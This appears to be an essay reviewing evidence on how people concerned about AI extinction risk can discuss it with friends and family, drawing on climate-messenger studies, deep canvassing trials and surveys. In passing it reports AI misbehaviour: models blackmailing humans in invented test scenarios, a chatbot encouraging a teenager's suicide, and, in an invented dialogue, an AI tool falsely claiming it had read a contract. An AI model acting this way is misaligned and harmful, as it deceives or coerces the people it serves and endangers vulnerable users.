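The Climate Project asked a lot of its volunteers. Shelly Kath, a lawyer who joined in 2006 and took a break from practicing law to work on the project, described the requirements in McGill Reporter's *Becoming an instrument of (climate) change* (2007). Applicants had to show passion for the subject, sound knowledge and the ability to speak to large groups. They attended two and a half days of training in Nashville and promised to give at least ten presentations within a year. Harrison, another trained presenter, recalls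 in *How “Inconvenient” is Al Gore's Climate Message?* (2009) that the training stressed face-to-face communication and local examples. Gore also warned presenters that too much gloom could move people "from denial to despair without stopping to act", which is close to what Witte's model predicts.

By 2009 the project had more than 3,000 presenters worldwide. If each gave ten talks to 50 new people, they would have reached 1.5 million, an impressive number for volunteers but a small share of the voters in the countries involved. Nisbet and Kotcher reviewed earlier research and described the campaigns, so their paper is more useful as a guide to running a campaign than as evidence that campaigns work. They called the We campaign's digital results relatively modest and warned that online organizing could give activists "a false sense of efficacy", as quoted in Big Think's *We Can Solve It?*.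 Nisbet later wrote in Big Think's *Public Opinion and Political Participation in the Climate Change Debate* that engaged citizens had influenced companies, cities and states but had not created the conditions for a national climate law.

Some communities may also have no opinion leaders to recruit. *When Leaders Are Hard to Find* reviews two studies of rural populations in which researchers tried and failed to identify opinion leaders.

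Someone worried about AI may already know a person others consult, such as a union representative or the organizer of a parents' group, and can talk with them without training as a presenter. Part of approaching such a person is letting them talk. The National Academies' *Climate Change Education* (2011) reports that when the National Wildlife Federation piloted climate courses for leaders of hunting and angling groups, participants asked for local examples, a sharp focus on wildlife, and plenty of time to describe what they had seen. A similar approach for AI might be to ask a teacher how AI has affected homework before mentioning extinction.

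### Children who changed their parents' minds

The best experimental evidence that the choice of messenger matters comes from schools in coastal North Carolina. Lawson and colleagues (2019) tested whether climate lessons for children aged 10 to 14 would make their parents more concerned about climate change. They randomly assigned 26 science teachers to teach either new climate lessons or their usual ones. The new lessons included classroom activities, a local field project and an interview with a parent. Before and after the school year, children and parents answered questions about their concern, scored from −8 to +8. The analysis covered 292 parents from 238 families.

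Concern rose 2.05 points more among children who had the new lessons than among the control group, and 4.29 points more among their parents than among the control parents. It rose most among conservative parents, who had started with the least concern. Fathers gained more than mothers, and daughters raised their parents' concern more than sons did.

The headline figure for parents looks too high. In the study's regression, the lessons raised children's concern by 1.55 points, and each extra point for a child went with about 0.82 points for a parent. The lessons also went with a further 1.57 points for parents whose children had changed by the same amount. Leaving aside small differences between groups, the total is

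1.57 + 0.82 × 1.55 ≈ 2.8 points.

That would still be a large effect for this field. But more than half of it remains after accounting for the children's change in concern. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the effect worked entirely through that change. The interview may have made parents think about the subject whatever their child felt. According to Scientific American, the parents could also visit the outdoor projects.

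The findings about which parents changed most are shakier. An estimate should be at least about twice its standard error to be significant at the usual 5% level. The paper marks the interactions between the child's change and the parent's politics, the parent's sex and the child's sex as significant, but the published estimates are only about 1.8, 1.1 and 1.4 times their standard errors.

The design also weakened as the study went on. Five teachers withdrew after losing teaching time to a hurricane, four of them from the group assigned to the new lessons. In the second year every teacher taught the new lessons, so that year had no control group of its own.

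Lawson and colleagues suggest that parents listened because they trust their children, and because politics shapes children's views of climate change less than it shapes adults'. A conservative father, for example, is less likely to suspect his 12-year-old of having an agenda than to suspect a campaigner. The interview questions probably helped too. Children asked whether their parents had noticed changes in the weather or the sea level, and Lawson told Scientific American that the team had left out climate change to make the questions more ideologically neutral.

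Earlier programs on saving energy and on flooding also changed parents through their children, which supports the general idea. These were not replications of the climate experiment, and Lawson and colleagues expected their own results to apply best to other coastal areas. An adult who raises AI risk with their parents is also in a different position from a schoolchild, because the parents have had decades to form an opinion of that adult's judgment. What carries over most easily is the method of asking about the listener's own experience. (Whether to discuss extinction with one's own young children is a separate question.)

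### Whom people trust about AI

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 US adults. Of those surveyed, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten were not confident that companies would develop and use it responsibly. Democrats were more doubtful than Republicans about both. The Future of Life Institute found that people trust university researchers more.

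Surveys like these mostly compare institutions, so the case for friends and family again relies on climate research. The University of Florida's *The messenger is the message* explains that people trust family, friends and co-workers on climate change partly because they belong to the same community. Scientists and political leaders seem like outsiders, and lack the credibility that comes from sharing a listener's values and showing goodwill.

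That kind of trust concerns motives. A listener can be sure that a friend means well and still doubt that the friend understands AI. The listener may accept that the head of an AI company knows the technology but suspect a sales pitch. If the University of Florida's explanation holds for AI, a friend starts with an advantage on motives but usually has none on knowledge.

A speaker can be most convincing about things that need no expertise, such as why they are worried and what changed their mind. For claims about what AI systems can do, they will usually need to cite someone else, preferably a researcher with no financial stake in the subject. A speaker who works in AI knows more, but listeners may wonder whether the job biases what they say.

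Some listeners will check what they hear with a chatbot. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that half of US adults had at least some trust in information from AI in November 2025, and so did 80% of those who used it daily in their personal lives. Daily users were also the most optimistic, with 66% expecting AI to make society better over the next 20 years, compared with 19% of people who never used it. The survey cannot show whether using AI makes people optimistic or whether optimistic people use it more. Either way, a friend who talks to a chatbot every day is more likely to disagree with a worried speaker than one who never uses AI.

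### Why the easiest listeners may already agree

Friends tend to resemble each other. People meet through schools, jobs and neighborhoods that sort them by age, education and income, and they prefer the company of people like themselves. Someone who talks only to close friends will therefore reach many people who share their outlook, and may think the whole country shares it too.

This problem is probably milder for AI risk than for climate change, because friends who all vote the same way can still disagree about AI. Education may divide social circles more. In the NORC survey, 78% of people with a bachelor's degree used AI in their personal lives, compared with 50% of those with a high school education or less.

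In 1973, the sociologist Mark Granovetter argued that news can spread further through distant acquaintances than through close friends. Close friends tend to know each other, so news that passes between them keeps reaching the same people, while acquaintances can carry it into other circles. If a speaker already knows 70 of a close friend's 100 contacts, the friend can raise AI risk with only 30 people the speaker doesn't know. An acquaintance with 100 contacts, five of whom the speaker knows, could raise it with 95.

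Acquaintances also have less reason to listen or to pass on what they hear. In this example, the acquaintance reaches more new people than the friend only if they are more than about a third as likely to mention the subject to each new person.

The listener's party may matter more when the speaker wants political action. Page and Ruebeck note in *Reaching across the aisle* (2023) that action by citizens of both parties could help build coalitions in Congress, but that dislike of the other party may keep people from working together. Someone who recruits only fellow Democrats may do little to influence a Republican senator.

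### Ranking ten contacts

The following invented example shows how the best listener changes with the speaker's aim. Trust runs from 1 to 5 and covers both motives and knowledge. Reach is the number of people the contact talks to regularly whom the speaker doesn't know. The scores use simple rules:

- **Persuasion:** trust × 3 for someone unsure, × 1 for someone dismissive and × 0 for someone already worried.
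- **Recruitment:** trust × reach × 3 for someone worried, × 1 for someone unsure and × 0 for someone dismissive.
- **Mutual support:** trust for someone worried, and 0 for everyone else.

| Contact | Trust | Present view | Reach | Persuasion | Recruitment | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest friend | 5 | Worried | 2 | 0 | 30 | **5** |
| Brother | 5 | Unsure | 5 | **15** | 25 | 0 |
| Mother | 5 | Dismissive | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
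| Cousin | 4 | Worried | 8 | 0 | 96 | 4 |
| Choir director | 3 | Worried | 40 | 0 | **360** | 3 |
| Colleague | 3 | Unsure | 15 | 9 | 45 | 0 |
| Uncle | 3 | Dismissive | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Former classmate | 2 | Worried | 30 | 0 | 180 | 2 |
| Neighbor | 2 | Unsure | 20 | 6 | 40 | 0 |
| School board member | 1 | Unsure | 100 | 3 | 100 | 0 |

The brother is the best person to persuade because he trusts the speaker and hasn't made up his mind. The oldest friend already agrees and knows few new people, so talking to them does little to spread concern, but they are the best person to turn to when the subject becomes hard to bear. For recruitment, which here means asking someone to act and bring in others, the choir director is by far the best choice, despite only moderate trust.

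The weights are guesses, and some of the results depend on them. If dismissive people were as easy to persuade as unsure ones, the mother would tie with the brother. Lawson and colleagues' result for conservative parents suggests this is possible, though the evidence for it is weak. The recruitment scores also assume that someone with twice as many contacts passes the subject on to twice as many people. Using the square root of reach instead leaves the choir director first but drops the school board member from third place to seventh.

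The persuasion score measures only whether the contact believes AI is dangerous, so a speaker who wants worried people to make AI risk a higher priority should start with the recruitment column.

The present view column is the most likely to be wrong, because the speaker may have guessed it. If the choir director thinks the subject is nonsense, their recruitment score falls from 360 to zero, so it is worth asking them what they think before making plans that depend on them.

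## Holding the conversation

Most tips for difficult conversations come with no evidence that they work, but researchers have tested deep canvassing in several randomized trials. In these structured conversations, a canvasser (someone who visits voters at home for a campaign) listens without judging, and both people share personal experiences. No published trial appears to have tested it on AI risk.

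### The procedure

Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, describe conversations of about ten minutes with voters who were not expecting a visit. For two people who already know each other, the procedure would look like this:

1. Ask permission. A voter can close the door on a canvasser, but a guest at dinner can't easily leave, so the speaker should ask whether it's a good time.
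2. Ask for the listener's view on a scale, such as 0 to 10, and what they see on each side of the question.
3. Listen without correcting. Canvassers show interest in the voter's view and don't criticize it, even when it is hostile.
4. Exchange personal stories. In conversations about immigration, canvassers talked about immigrants they knew and asked voters about a time when someone had shown them compassion.
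5. Draw out the listener's own reasoning by asking what the stories mean to them. Canvassers hope that voters will say aloud something that conflicts with their earlier view.
6. State one's own view and the reasons for it. Canvassers also wait until this point to clear up factual mistakes.
7. Ask again, including whether the conversation changed anything and why.

The theory behind the method is that people resist persuasion to protect their self-image. Changing their mind means admitting they were wrong, and they don't like to feel manipulated. People dispute stories less than arguments, and respectful listening is supposed to make it less threatening for them to change their mind.

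### The trials

Kalla and Broockman have run four trials with a similar design. They invited registered voters by mail to take a series of online surveys that seemed unrelated to any campaign, then randomly divided those who answered into groups. Canvassers had the conversation being tested with one group and a brief chat about something else, such as recycling, with another. Because canvassers visited both groups, the researchers could use later surveys to compare the people who came to the door in each.

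In the first trial, in Miami, 501 voters came to the door. The conversation about transgender people raised voters' warmth toward them by about 10 points on a 0-to-100 scale, and these voters were still more accepting three months later. The next three trials used organizations with no experience of this kind of canvassing, and the effects were at most half as large.

| Trial | Version | Average length (minutes) | Effect (standard deviations) | Last survey |
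|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, transgender people | Stories and video | 10 | 0.16 | 3 months |
| Tennessee and California, unauthorized immigrants | With stories | 11 | 0.08 | About 4.5 months |
| The same | Without stories | 5 | 0.02 (could be chance) | About 4.5 months |
| Four US cities, transgender people | Stories and video | 10.5 | 0.08 | 1 month |
| The same | Video only | 7.7 | 0.08 | 1 month |
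| The same four cities, by phone | Stories | 6.6 | 0.04 | 1 month |

These are averages over everyone who came to the door or answered the phone, including people who ended the conversation early. If half of them would otherwise have supported a policy, an effect of 0.08 raises support to about 53%, or one extra supporter for every 31 people reached. Among those who began the immigration conversation, the estimate is 0.12, or one in 21. Kalla and Broockman say that a campaign would need very many conversations to shift public opinion noticeably.

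The immigration trial is the most informative because it also tested conversations without the nonjudgmental exchange of stories. Canvassers reached 2,374 people. Some heard the arguments and had their misconceptions addressed but exchanged no stories, and their attitudes did not detectably change. With the stories, the share of pro-immigrant policies that people strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%. The conversations without stories were also less than half as long, so length could explain the different results. Kalla and Broockman reply that filling the extra time with something else would have created a new difference between the groups, and that the longer version in the four-city trial did no better than the shorter one.

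### Ordinary campaign contact

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing field experiments with nine of their own. Their best estimate is that mail, phone calls and canvassing have no effect on which candidate Americans vote for in a general election. Contact long before the election often had an effect at first, but the effect faded before election day.

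The review measured votes for candidates, while the deep canvassing trials measured attitudes to groups of people and to policies, so comparing that zero with the 0.08 doesn't show that deep canvassing works where ordinary canvassing fails. The immigration trial's version without stories is a fairer comparison, because it dealt with the same subject at the same time.

The review as a whole is less discouraging for AI risk than its headline result. Campaign contact did persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party. Opinion on AI is still loosely tied to party, so a conversation about it may also be more likely to persuade. Kalla and Broockman also argue that late contact fails because voters have already heard everything they care to remember. After the publicity of September 2026, that may be true of the basic warning about AI, but it probably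 isn't true of a friend's own reasons for taking it seriously.

### Whether the stories or the listening matter

Deep canvassing combines several techniques, and later research has tried to separate their effects. In *Listen for a change?* (2025), professional canvassers talked by video with 1,485 people about unauthorized immigration, for about ten minutes each. The researchers separately randomized whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an immigrant and whether the canvasser listened well. The story changed attitudes for at least five weeks. Good listening made people think better of the canvasser, but the story persuaded just as well without it.

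*Harmony in Political Discourse?* (Itzchakov, Navon and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that good listening made people more open to political opponents without changing their political attitudes. *Using Motivational Interviewing to reduce threats in conversations about environmental behavior* tested training in a counseling style that draws out people's own reasons for change. Environmental attitudes and intentions rose slightly after the conversations, but the training made no difference to either.

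So a speaker shouldn't expect listening to convert anyone. But it can help the speaker be liked, which matters more to a friend than to a canvasser because the friend will see this person again. Listening also lets the speaker find out what the other person thinks, and that view may be better informed than the speaker's own.

Stories may be less powerful on some subjects. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had strangers try to persuade each other about British policies in typed conversations. Ordinary people shifted their partner's attitude by 4.7 points on a 100-point scale, and champion debaters by 8.3. Human persuaders reported relying more on stories, shared values or open questions than on facts in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, but the persuaders chose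 their own approach, so the comparison was not randomized.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, did randomize the persuasion strategy, but with chatbots as the persuaders. Chatbots told to use deep canvassing persuaded people less than chatbots simply told to be as persuasive as possible, and those told to provide information persuaded people most. Deep canvassing depends on sharing personal experiences, which a chatbot doesn't have, so this is a poor test of the method. Still, these two studies are a reason not to treat facts as useless.

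The effects of the typed conversations also faded. In the 2026 study's follow-up survey five to ten months later, the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero.

### Deep canvassing on climate change

Climate policy is the closest issue to AI risk that the method has been used on. Neighbours United, an environmental group in British Columbia, canvassed two small towns. In Trail it sought support for a local commitment to renewable energy, and in Cranbrook for ending tax breaks for oil and gas companies. Its *Changing the Climate and Energy Conversation* reports "persuasion rates" of 40.1% and 37.3%, far above anything in the randomized trials.

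Those rates count only people whose first rating left room for a significant change. Among everyone canvassers spoke with, 264 of 1,181 people in Trail (22%) and 66 of 661 in Cranbrook (10%) changed their rating enough to count. There was no control group, and people seem to have given their second rating to the canvasser who had just tried to persuade them, so some were probably being polite. Neighbours United later invited residents of both towns to community discussions. Nine people came, and none of them had changed their minds during a canvassing conversation.

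Montana Burgess, who runs the group, told 60 activists to "get out of fact land, and get into story-sharing land", according to Sierra Club Canada. She began with a story about her six-year-old daughter, whose severe asthma flares up with the summer wildfires. Few people who worry about AI risk have a personal story like that to tell.

### How well the method fits AI risk

The evidence in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) favored "perspective-getting", or hearing about the experiences of someone from the group in question. Kalla and Broockman name climate change as a subject on which personal stories may be hard to share and draw out. This is even harder with AI risk, because an AI catastrophe is a forecast and nobody has experienced one.

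Two details of the trials make the problem look less severe. Voters didn't need to know any immigrants to answer the question about compassion, because it was about a parallel experience in their own lives. A speaker could ask about a time when the listener had to rely on something nobody had checked, or when someone else took a risk on their behalf without asking. In the four-city trial, a video of a stranger's experience worked about as well alone as with the participants' own stories, although the trial was too small to rule out a meaningful difference. A speaker without a dramatic story can therefore tell someone else's.

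Some stories work better than others. The organizations in the immigration trial prepared for about two months, and spent about six weeks of that testing different questions on voters. They dropped a question about a time when the voter had shown compassion to someone else, because it produced less understanding. Nobody has done this work for conversations about AI risk.

The canvassers were also trained strangers who left after ten minutes, whereas a sister or an old friend has a known opinion, a history with the listener and a stake in the answer. Pretending to be neutral would therefore be unconvincing and slightly insulting. It is better to admit the interest ("I've been worrying about this and I'd like to know what you think") and then listen. The final rating is also less reliable between friends, since it is easy to say "maybe a 5" to please someone. In a family with a long history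 of arguments, even the first question may sound like the start of another.

Using stories to support a forecast also raises an ethical problem. A story about an immigrant is at least about the kind of person the policy affects, but a story about a chatbot that lied shows that current systems can be unreliable and provides very little evidence about the probability of extinction. Stories persuade partly because people examine them less critically than arguments, so the speaker has reason to explain how little the story proves.

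In deep canvassing, the speaker asks before telling, explains how they came to be worried, and lets the listener reason aloud. These practices are worth keeping, but the rating scale is optional.

### The advice in the AI guides

The guides from the Center for AI Safety and ControlAI share some techniques with deep canvassing, but neither describes the full procedure. The table compares their main advice with the evidence.

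| Advice | Given by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Listen first and find out what worries the other person | Center for AI Safety, ControlAI | Improves how people see the speaker, but does not seem to persuade by itself |
| Tell the story of how you became concerned | Center for AI Safety | Stories have the best support in the trials, though on other subjects |
| Use everyday language | Center for AI Safety, ControlAI | The trials did not test it, but it costs nothing |
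| Point to real incidents | Center for AI Safety | A stranger's story changed attitudes to a group; an incident says little about extinction |
| Quote company leaders and famous scientists | ControlAI | Weak: expert opinion did worst in AI Impacts' small poll, and some people suspect marketing |
| Move from today's AI to near-term and then long-term risks | ControlAI | Untested, and it follows the speaker's reasoning instead of the listener's |
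| Acknowledge a doubt, then "bridge" to the core message | ControlAI | Resembles the immigration conversation without stories, which had no detectable effect |
| Offer hope and something to do | Center for AI Safety, ControlAI | Fits Witte's model of fear, but these trials did not test it |

The "bridging" advice is the furthest from deep canvassing. ControlAI's sample reply to a skeptic is that the heads of AI companies, who know the technology best, are worried. That may be worth mentioning, but it doesn't answer someone who finds the argument for extinction risk unconvincing. Asking which part they find implausible would at least show what needs an answer. ControlAI advises its readers to be humble and present several viewpoints where appropriate, but everyone it suggests quoting is worried.

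Some of the examples need care too. ControlAI's first sample line compares AI to climate change, which could make the topic partisan when it has so far mostly avoided that. The Center for AI Safety lists AIs blackmailing humans among "real incidents", but the best-known cases come from tests in which Anthropic gave its own and other companies' models an invented scenario. These cases are still worrying, and a speaker can explain in one extra sentence that they happened in tests. The guide also refers to the US AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed in 2025.

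The Center for AI Safety's *How to Talk About AI Safety*, a shorter version of the guide, advises mentioning that engineers and policymakers are already developing safeguards, because reassurance makes the problem feel solvable. Informed people disagree about whether it can be solved in time. A speaker who doubts that it can may still say that people are working on the problem, but shouldn't offer more reassurance than they believe is justified.

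### Opening with jobs or children

Both organizations advise starting from what the listener already cares about. Jobs and children are obvious choices, since they did much better than extinction in the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues. The objection is that opening with jobs misleads people if the speaker's real worry is extinction, and can look like a sales technique.

There is a reasonable case for starting with jobs even when the speaker is motivated by fear of extinction. Conversations usually start with a shared concern, and people don't have to declare all their motives before asking about someone's work. Many people who fear extinction also worry about jobs. If the listener mentions their job first, it is polite to talk about it.

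Talking about a smaller worry is misleading when the speaker hides a larger one or only pretends to care about the smaller one. A listener who agrees to support a campaign because of jobs may feel tricked on learning that it is mainly about extinction. They were entitled to know that before deciding, and might have decided differently.

The Center for AI Safety's guide comes close to another mistake when it suggests that worries about unemployment are often worries about people losing control over their own lives. That is true for some people, but someone afraid of missing the rent is worried about money, and will notice if a friend turns that into a point about human disempowerment. Examples involving children call for even more care. The guide mentions a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to commit suicide. That death matters in itself, and it shows that a company failed to make its product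 behave as intended. A parent who realizes that a friend mentioned it only to bring up another subject will feel used, with good reason.

A simple test is whether the listener would feel deceived on learning what the speaker had in mind from the start. The speaker can avoid this by mentioning extinction in the first few minutes, for example by saying, "The jobs side worries me too, but there's something less certain and much worse that I think about more." Some listeners will lose interest at that point, but they wouldn't have learned anything about AI risk from a conversation that stayed on jobs.

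### Stating probabilities and disagreement

A probability of catastrophe means little unless the listener knows who estimated it, what outcome they meant and what period it covers. ControlAI quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation". Someone who repeats this as "the head of Anthropic thinks there's a 25% chance we all die" has changed the outcome and dropped the lower number.

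An accurate way to summarize researchers' views is to say, "In a big 2023 survey, the typical AI researcher put the chance of extinction or something about as bad at around 5%. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on how the question was worded, said at least 10%. Some well-known researchers think the whole idea is wrong, and nobody can check who is right." This is clumsier than "experts say AI could kill us all", but it conveys both the danger and the disagreement among researchers. The 5% figure belongs in the summary even though it may reassure someone who had feared worse.

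Comparisons need the same care. Few people would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing, which helps to explain why a small probability of extinction could matter. But the comparison doesn't show that an estimate of AI risk is reliable, because crash rates come from counting past crashes and AI risk has no such record.

Speakers should also give their own estimate, if they have one, and say how they got it. One way is to split the question into parts. Suppose the speaker sees a 60% chance that AI far more capable than humans arrives within 20 years, a 30% chance that people then lose control of it, and a 30% chance that losing control leads to catastrophe. The result is

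0.60 × 0.30 × 0.30 ≈ 5%.

These numbers are invented, and the answer is only as good as the guesses, but the listener can see where they disagree. If the listener puts the first figure at 5% and accepts the other two, the total drops below half a percent, and the conversation can turn to how fast AI is improving instead of being an argument about doom in general.

Accuracy depends mostly on the speaker, because listeners are bad at catching errors. In the typed conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, how much people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. Inaccurate claims were also about as persuasive as accurate ones. A friend can therefore get away with exaggerating for quite a while, which makes it more tempting, but it is still dishonest.

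### A worked example

The following conversation is invented. Nina is worried about AI risk, and her brother Paul is a bookkeeper who hasn't made up his mind. They are washing up after dinner.

| Turn | Person | Words | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nina | "Can I ask you something about AI? We can leave it if you're tired." | Asks permission |
| 2 | Paul | "No, go on." | Agrees |
| 3 | Nina | "All this talk about it wiping people out. How seriously do you take that, from 0 to 10?" | Asks for his view on a scale |
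| 4 | Paul | "A 3? I'm more worried about my job." | Gives his view |
| 5 | Nina | "Why a 3 and not a 0?" | Asks what he sees on each side |
| 6 | Paul | "They don't seem to know how it works. But people have said computers would take over since we were kids." | Gives reasons on both sides |
| 7 | Nina | "They have. What's going on at work?" | Listens without correcting |
| 8 | Paul | "They got new software and let go the two people who checked invoices. In May we paid a supplier twice." | Tells his story |
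| 9 | Nina | "Ugh. Mine told me it had read a contract when it hadn't even opened it. I nearly sent the summary out." | Tells her story |
| 10 | Paul | "So it's bad at its job. That's not the end of the world." | Objects |
| 11 | Nina | "No, it isn't. Would you worry more or less if it were brilliant at its job?" | Concedes, then draws out his reasoning |
| 12 | Paul | "Less about the invoices. More if there was nobody left who could tell when it was wrong." | Reasons aloud |
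| 13 | Nina | "That's the bit that scares me. I'd say one in twenty that it ends in disaster for everyone. Some researchers say much more, some say it's nonsense." | States her view and the disagreement |
| 14 | Paul | "One in twenty's a lot. I don't know that I buy it." | Responds |
| 15 | Nina | "Fair enough. Still a 3?" | Asks again |
| 16 | Paul | "Maybe a 4. Pass me that pan." | Gives his new view |

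Nina mentions extinction in her second sentence on the subject, so when Paul brings up his job, she can discuss it without hiding anything. She doesn't present her story about the contract as proof, and she agrees when he points out that it isn't. Paul may have moved from 3 to 4 only to be kind to his sister. His remark in turn 12 is more promising, because he came up with it himself and may remember it the next time someone at work removes a check. If he had instead said, without qualification, that brilliant software would worry him less, Nina would have learned that they disagree about something more basic.

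### Two common failures

Suppose Paul had said, "Isn't this just *Terminator*?" and Nina had replied with Hinton's Nobel Prize, a survey, two company heads and a blackmail experiment. Paul goes quiet, and she mistakes his silence for interest and adds a sixth point. Adding more facts doesn't reliably persuade a doubtful listener. When Hackenburg and colleagues coached champion debaters, the debaters made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness did not detectably improve. Nina can recover by admitting that she talked too much and asking Paul what he meant: "Sorry, that was a speech. What sounds like *Terminator* to you?" If he says it's the idea of a machine that hates people, she can tell him that her worry doesn't depend on the machine hating anyone, and stop there. If he shrugs, she can ask about something else.

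The other failure is to overstate the case under pressure. Paul says that nobody serious believes this, and Nina, annoyed, answers that most experts think AI will probably kill everyone. He looks it up that night and finds the 5%. Now he has reason to doubt everything else she told him, including what was true. She should correct it as soon as she notices, even if that means messaging him the next day: "I got that wrong. Most of them don't think it's likely. A lot of them think the chance is too high to ignore, and so do I." Her case now sounds weaker than it did at dinner, but Paul can check it.

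## Limiting strain on relationships and on the speaker

Even a polite, accurate speaker can frighten or annoy a listener. Most published accounts of this come from people who felt strongly enough to post about it or talk to a reporter, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

### Partners who disagree

In *A Tale of Two Intelligences*, a post on the forum LessWrong, someone asks for advice about a partner who doesn't share their worry about AI. The writer loves her but isn't sure about staying with a person who is unconcerned about humanity's long-term future. In reply, a reader called Nisan asked whether the relationship needed agreement on every factual question, and whether the writer was considering any big life changes because of AI risk that the partner would object to.

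A couple can live for decades with different guesses about the future, as couples with different religions do. It is harder if one of them wants to stop saving for retirement. Suppose they have been investing $500 a month and stop for ten years. If the world carries on and the investments would have earned 5% a year, they will have over $77,000 less in savings. They could settle this without agreeing on the probability of extinction, for example by saving most of the money and spending the rest on a trip they would otherwise have put off.

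A worried person may also want their partner to understand why they are upset and keep them company, rather than agree with them. A skeptical partner can do this without changing their own mind, but may not realize that this is all the worried person wants unless that person says so directly.

The best measurement of how disagreement affects time with family concerns party politics, not AI or climate change. In 2018, the economists Keith Chen and Ryne Rohla used smartphone locations and local voting results to estimate how long Americans stayed at Thanksgiving dinner in 2016. When guests and hosts came from areas that had voted for opposing parties, dinners were 30 to 50 minutes shorter, compared with an average of 257 minutes. These families still spent more than three hours together. AI divides the parties less, so discussing it may shorten visits less, unless one guest talks only about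 AI.

### Friends who feel preached at

Some people who worry about AI have compared their own arguments to evangelism. Evangelists and people warning about AI both describe a danger to everyone that the listener can't see, and hope the listener will change their life in response. Many people are kind to a missionary without considering the message, and become less kind if the visits continue.

The resemblance to a religious warning helps explain why friends lose patience even with a speaker who has been accurate throughout. It isn't evidence against AI risk, because a warning can sound religious and still be correct. A speaker can reduce the problem by saying what would make them less worried, and by taking the listener's objections as seriously as they want their own arguments taken. They can also discuss a narrower question, such as whether companies should build machines they don't understand,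 instead of asking a friend to accept a whole outlook in one evening.

Sympathy can cause friction too. Suppose a friend hears about the speaker's concern over AI risk and says that it must be hard to live with such a fear. The friend means well, but is treating the speaker's state of mind as the problem rather than AI. It is better to accept the kindness ("Thanks, some weeks it is") and ask whether the friend wants to hear the reasons for the fear than to give the tempting reply that the friend is in just as much danger and ought to help. That reply assumes what the friend doubts, and it can easily sour the conversation.

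### Listeners who end up frightened

A listener who believes the speaker can come away worse off than one who doesn't. Lance Ulanoff, a technology journalist who usually calms people down about new gadgets, describes such a conversation in TechRadar's *I tried to reassure a friend about AI at a party*. An old school friend asked him when AI would take over and when people might fall in love with robots. They talked for about half an hour, but he couldn't persuade her that AI would spare certain jobs, and both became more uneasy, mainly for their children. When another friend later asked whether he had made her feel better, she laughed and said he had not.

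She had raised the subject herself and he had tried to reassure her, so a conversation may not end calmly even when the listener wants it and the speaker means well. His account also mentions nothing that either of them could do about the risk, and Witte's model predicts avoidance in that case.

Some parents first felt this fear because of social media, before any friend mentioned it. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), a CNN report, describes Molly Kinder, a mother of three in Washington who works on AI's effects on jobs. One September morning, just after taking her children to school, she read posts by AI insiders about human extinction and stopped in the street. She knew the field well, but said, "I immediately reacted to it as a mother." *Ebeveynler Yapay Zeka Korkusuyla Yüzleşiyor* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish news report, describes Liz Black, a writer near Philadelphia who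 thought for a long time about climate change before having a son. She now worries constantly about superintelligent machines. Kalaycı also writes that other mothers are looking for support in online forums and asking what it means to have brought children into this world.

Mentioning extinction to a parent may add to a fear they already have. Someone who has been losing sleep over the risk probably needs company more than another argument.

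### How common the distress is

Therapists say they are hearing more about AI. Coleman (2026), in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, cites Candice Thompson, a Silicon Valley therapist who now regularly discusses fears about AI with clients, including some outside the tech industry. Thriveworks' *Survey* (2026) found that one in four Americans felt anxious about AI. But Thriveworks sells therapy, and its figure covers anxiety about AI in general.

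The standard scale for measuring AI anxiety has the same limitation. *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Levels Among Healthcare Professionals*, a 2026 review, lists the scale's four parts: learning to use AI, losing work to it, people's lack of knowledge about it, and finding it frightening. Only the last comes close to fear of a catastrophe. *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* reports the answers of 3,270 German adults in January 2025. They scored 69.6 on average, on a scale from 21 to 147. This is about 3.3 out of 7 per question, where 1 is the lowest possible answer, so the average respondent was not very anxious about AI. Scores varied widely and were highest among groups such as women, older people and those with little education. They were also correlated with symptoms of depression and anxiety, but this doesn't show that AI made anyone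 ill, because anxious people tend to worry about many things.

In *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024) asked the public in Saudi Arabia more directly about existential fears. They used a one-time online questionnaire, which can't show whether hearing about a catastrophe causes distress. To find out, researchers would have to follow listeners for some weeks after a conversation about extinction, and no published study appears to have done so.

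### Whether talking relieves a shared fear

Climate research provides some evidence of how anxiety affects people, though it may not carry over to AI. In 2022, Charles Ogunbode and colleagues published a survey of 12,246 people in 32 countries. People who were more anxious about climate change had worse mental wellbeing in 31 of the countries. They also did more for the environment in 24 countries, but took part in more activism in only 12. Anxiety was therefore linked more consistently to worse wellbeing than to activism, which is the benefit that matters most for AI risk.

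Worry and distress don't always rise together. In Kühner and Zacher's German survey, people who knew more about climate change worried about it more but were less anxious. Sarah Schwartz and colleagues surveyed 284 American students and found a weaker link between climate anxiety and symptoms of depression among those who took collective action, but not among those who acted alone. Joining others may protect people, or people who are less depressed may find it easier to join.

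Talking can also make things worse. The psychologist Amanda Rose uses "co-rumination" to mean going over the same problems with a friend repeatedly, speculating about them and dwelling on the bad feelings. In a 2007 study, Rose and two colleagues followed 813 American schoolchildren for six months. Girls who co-ruminated more felt closer to their friends by the end, but also became more depressed and anxious. Boys who co-ruminated more also grew closer to their friends, but without a detectable rise in depression or anxiety.

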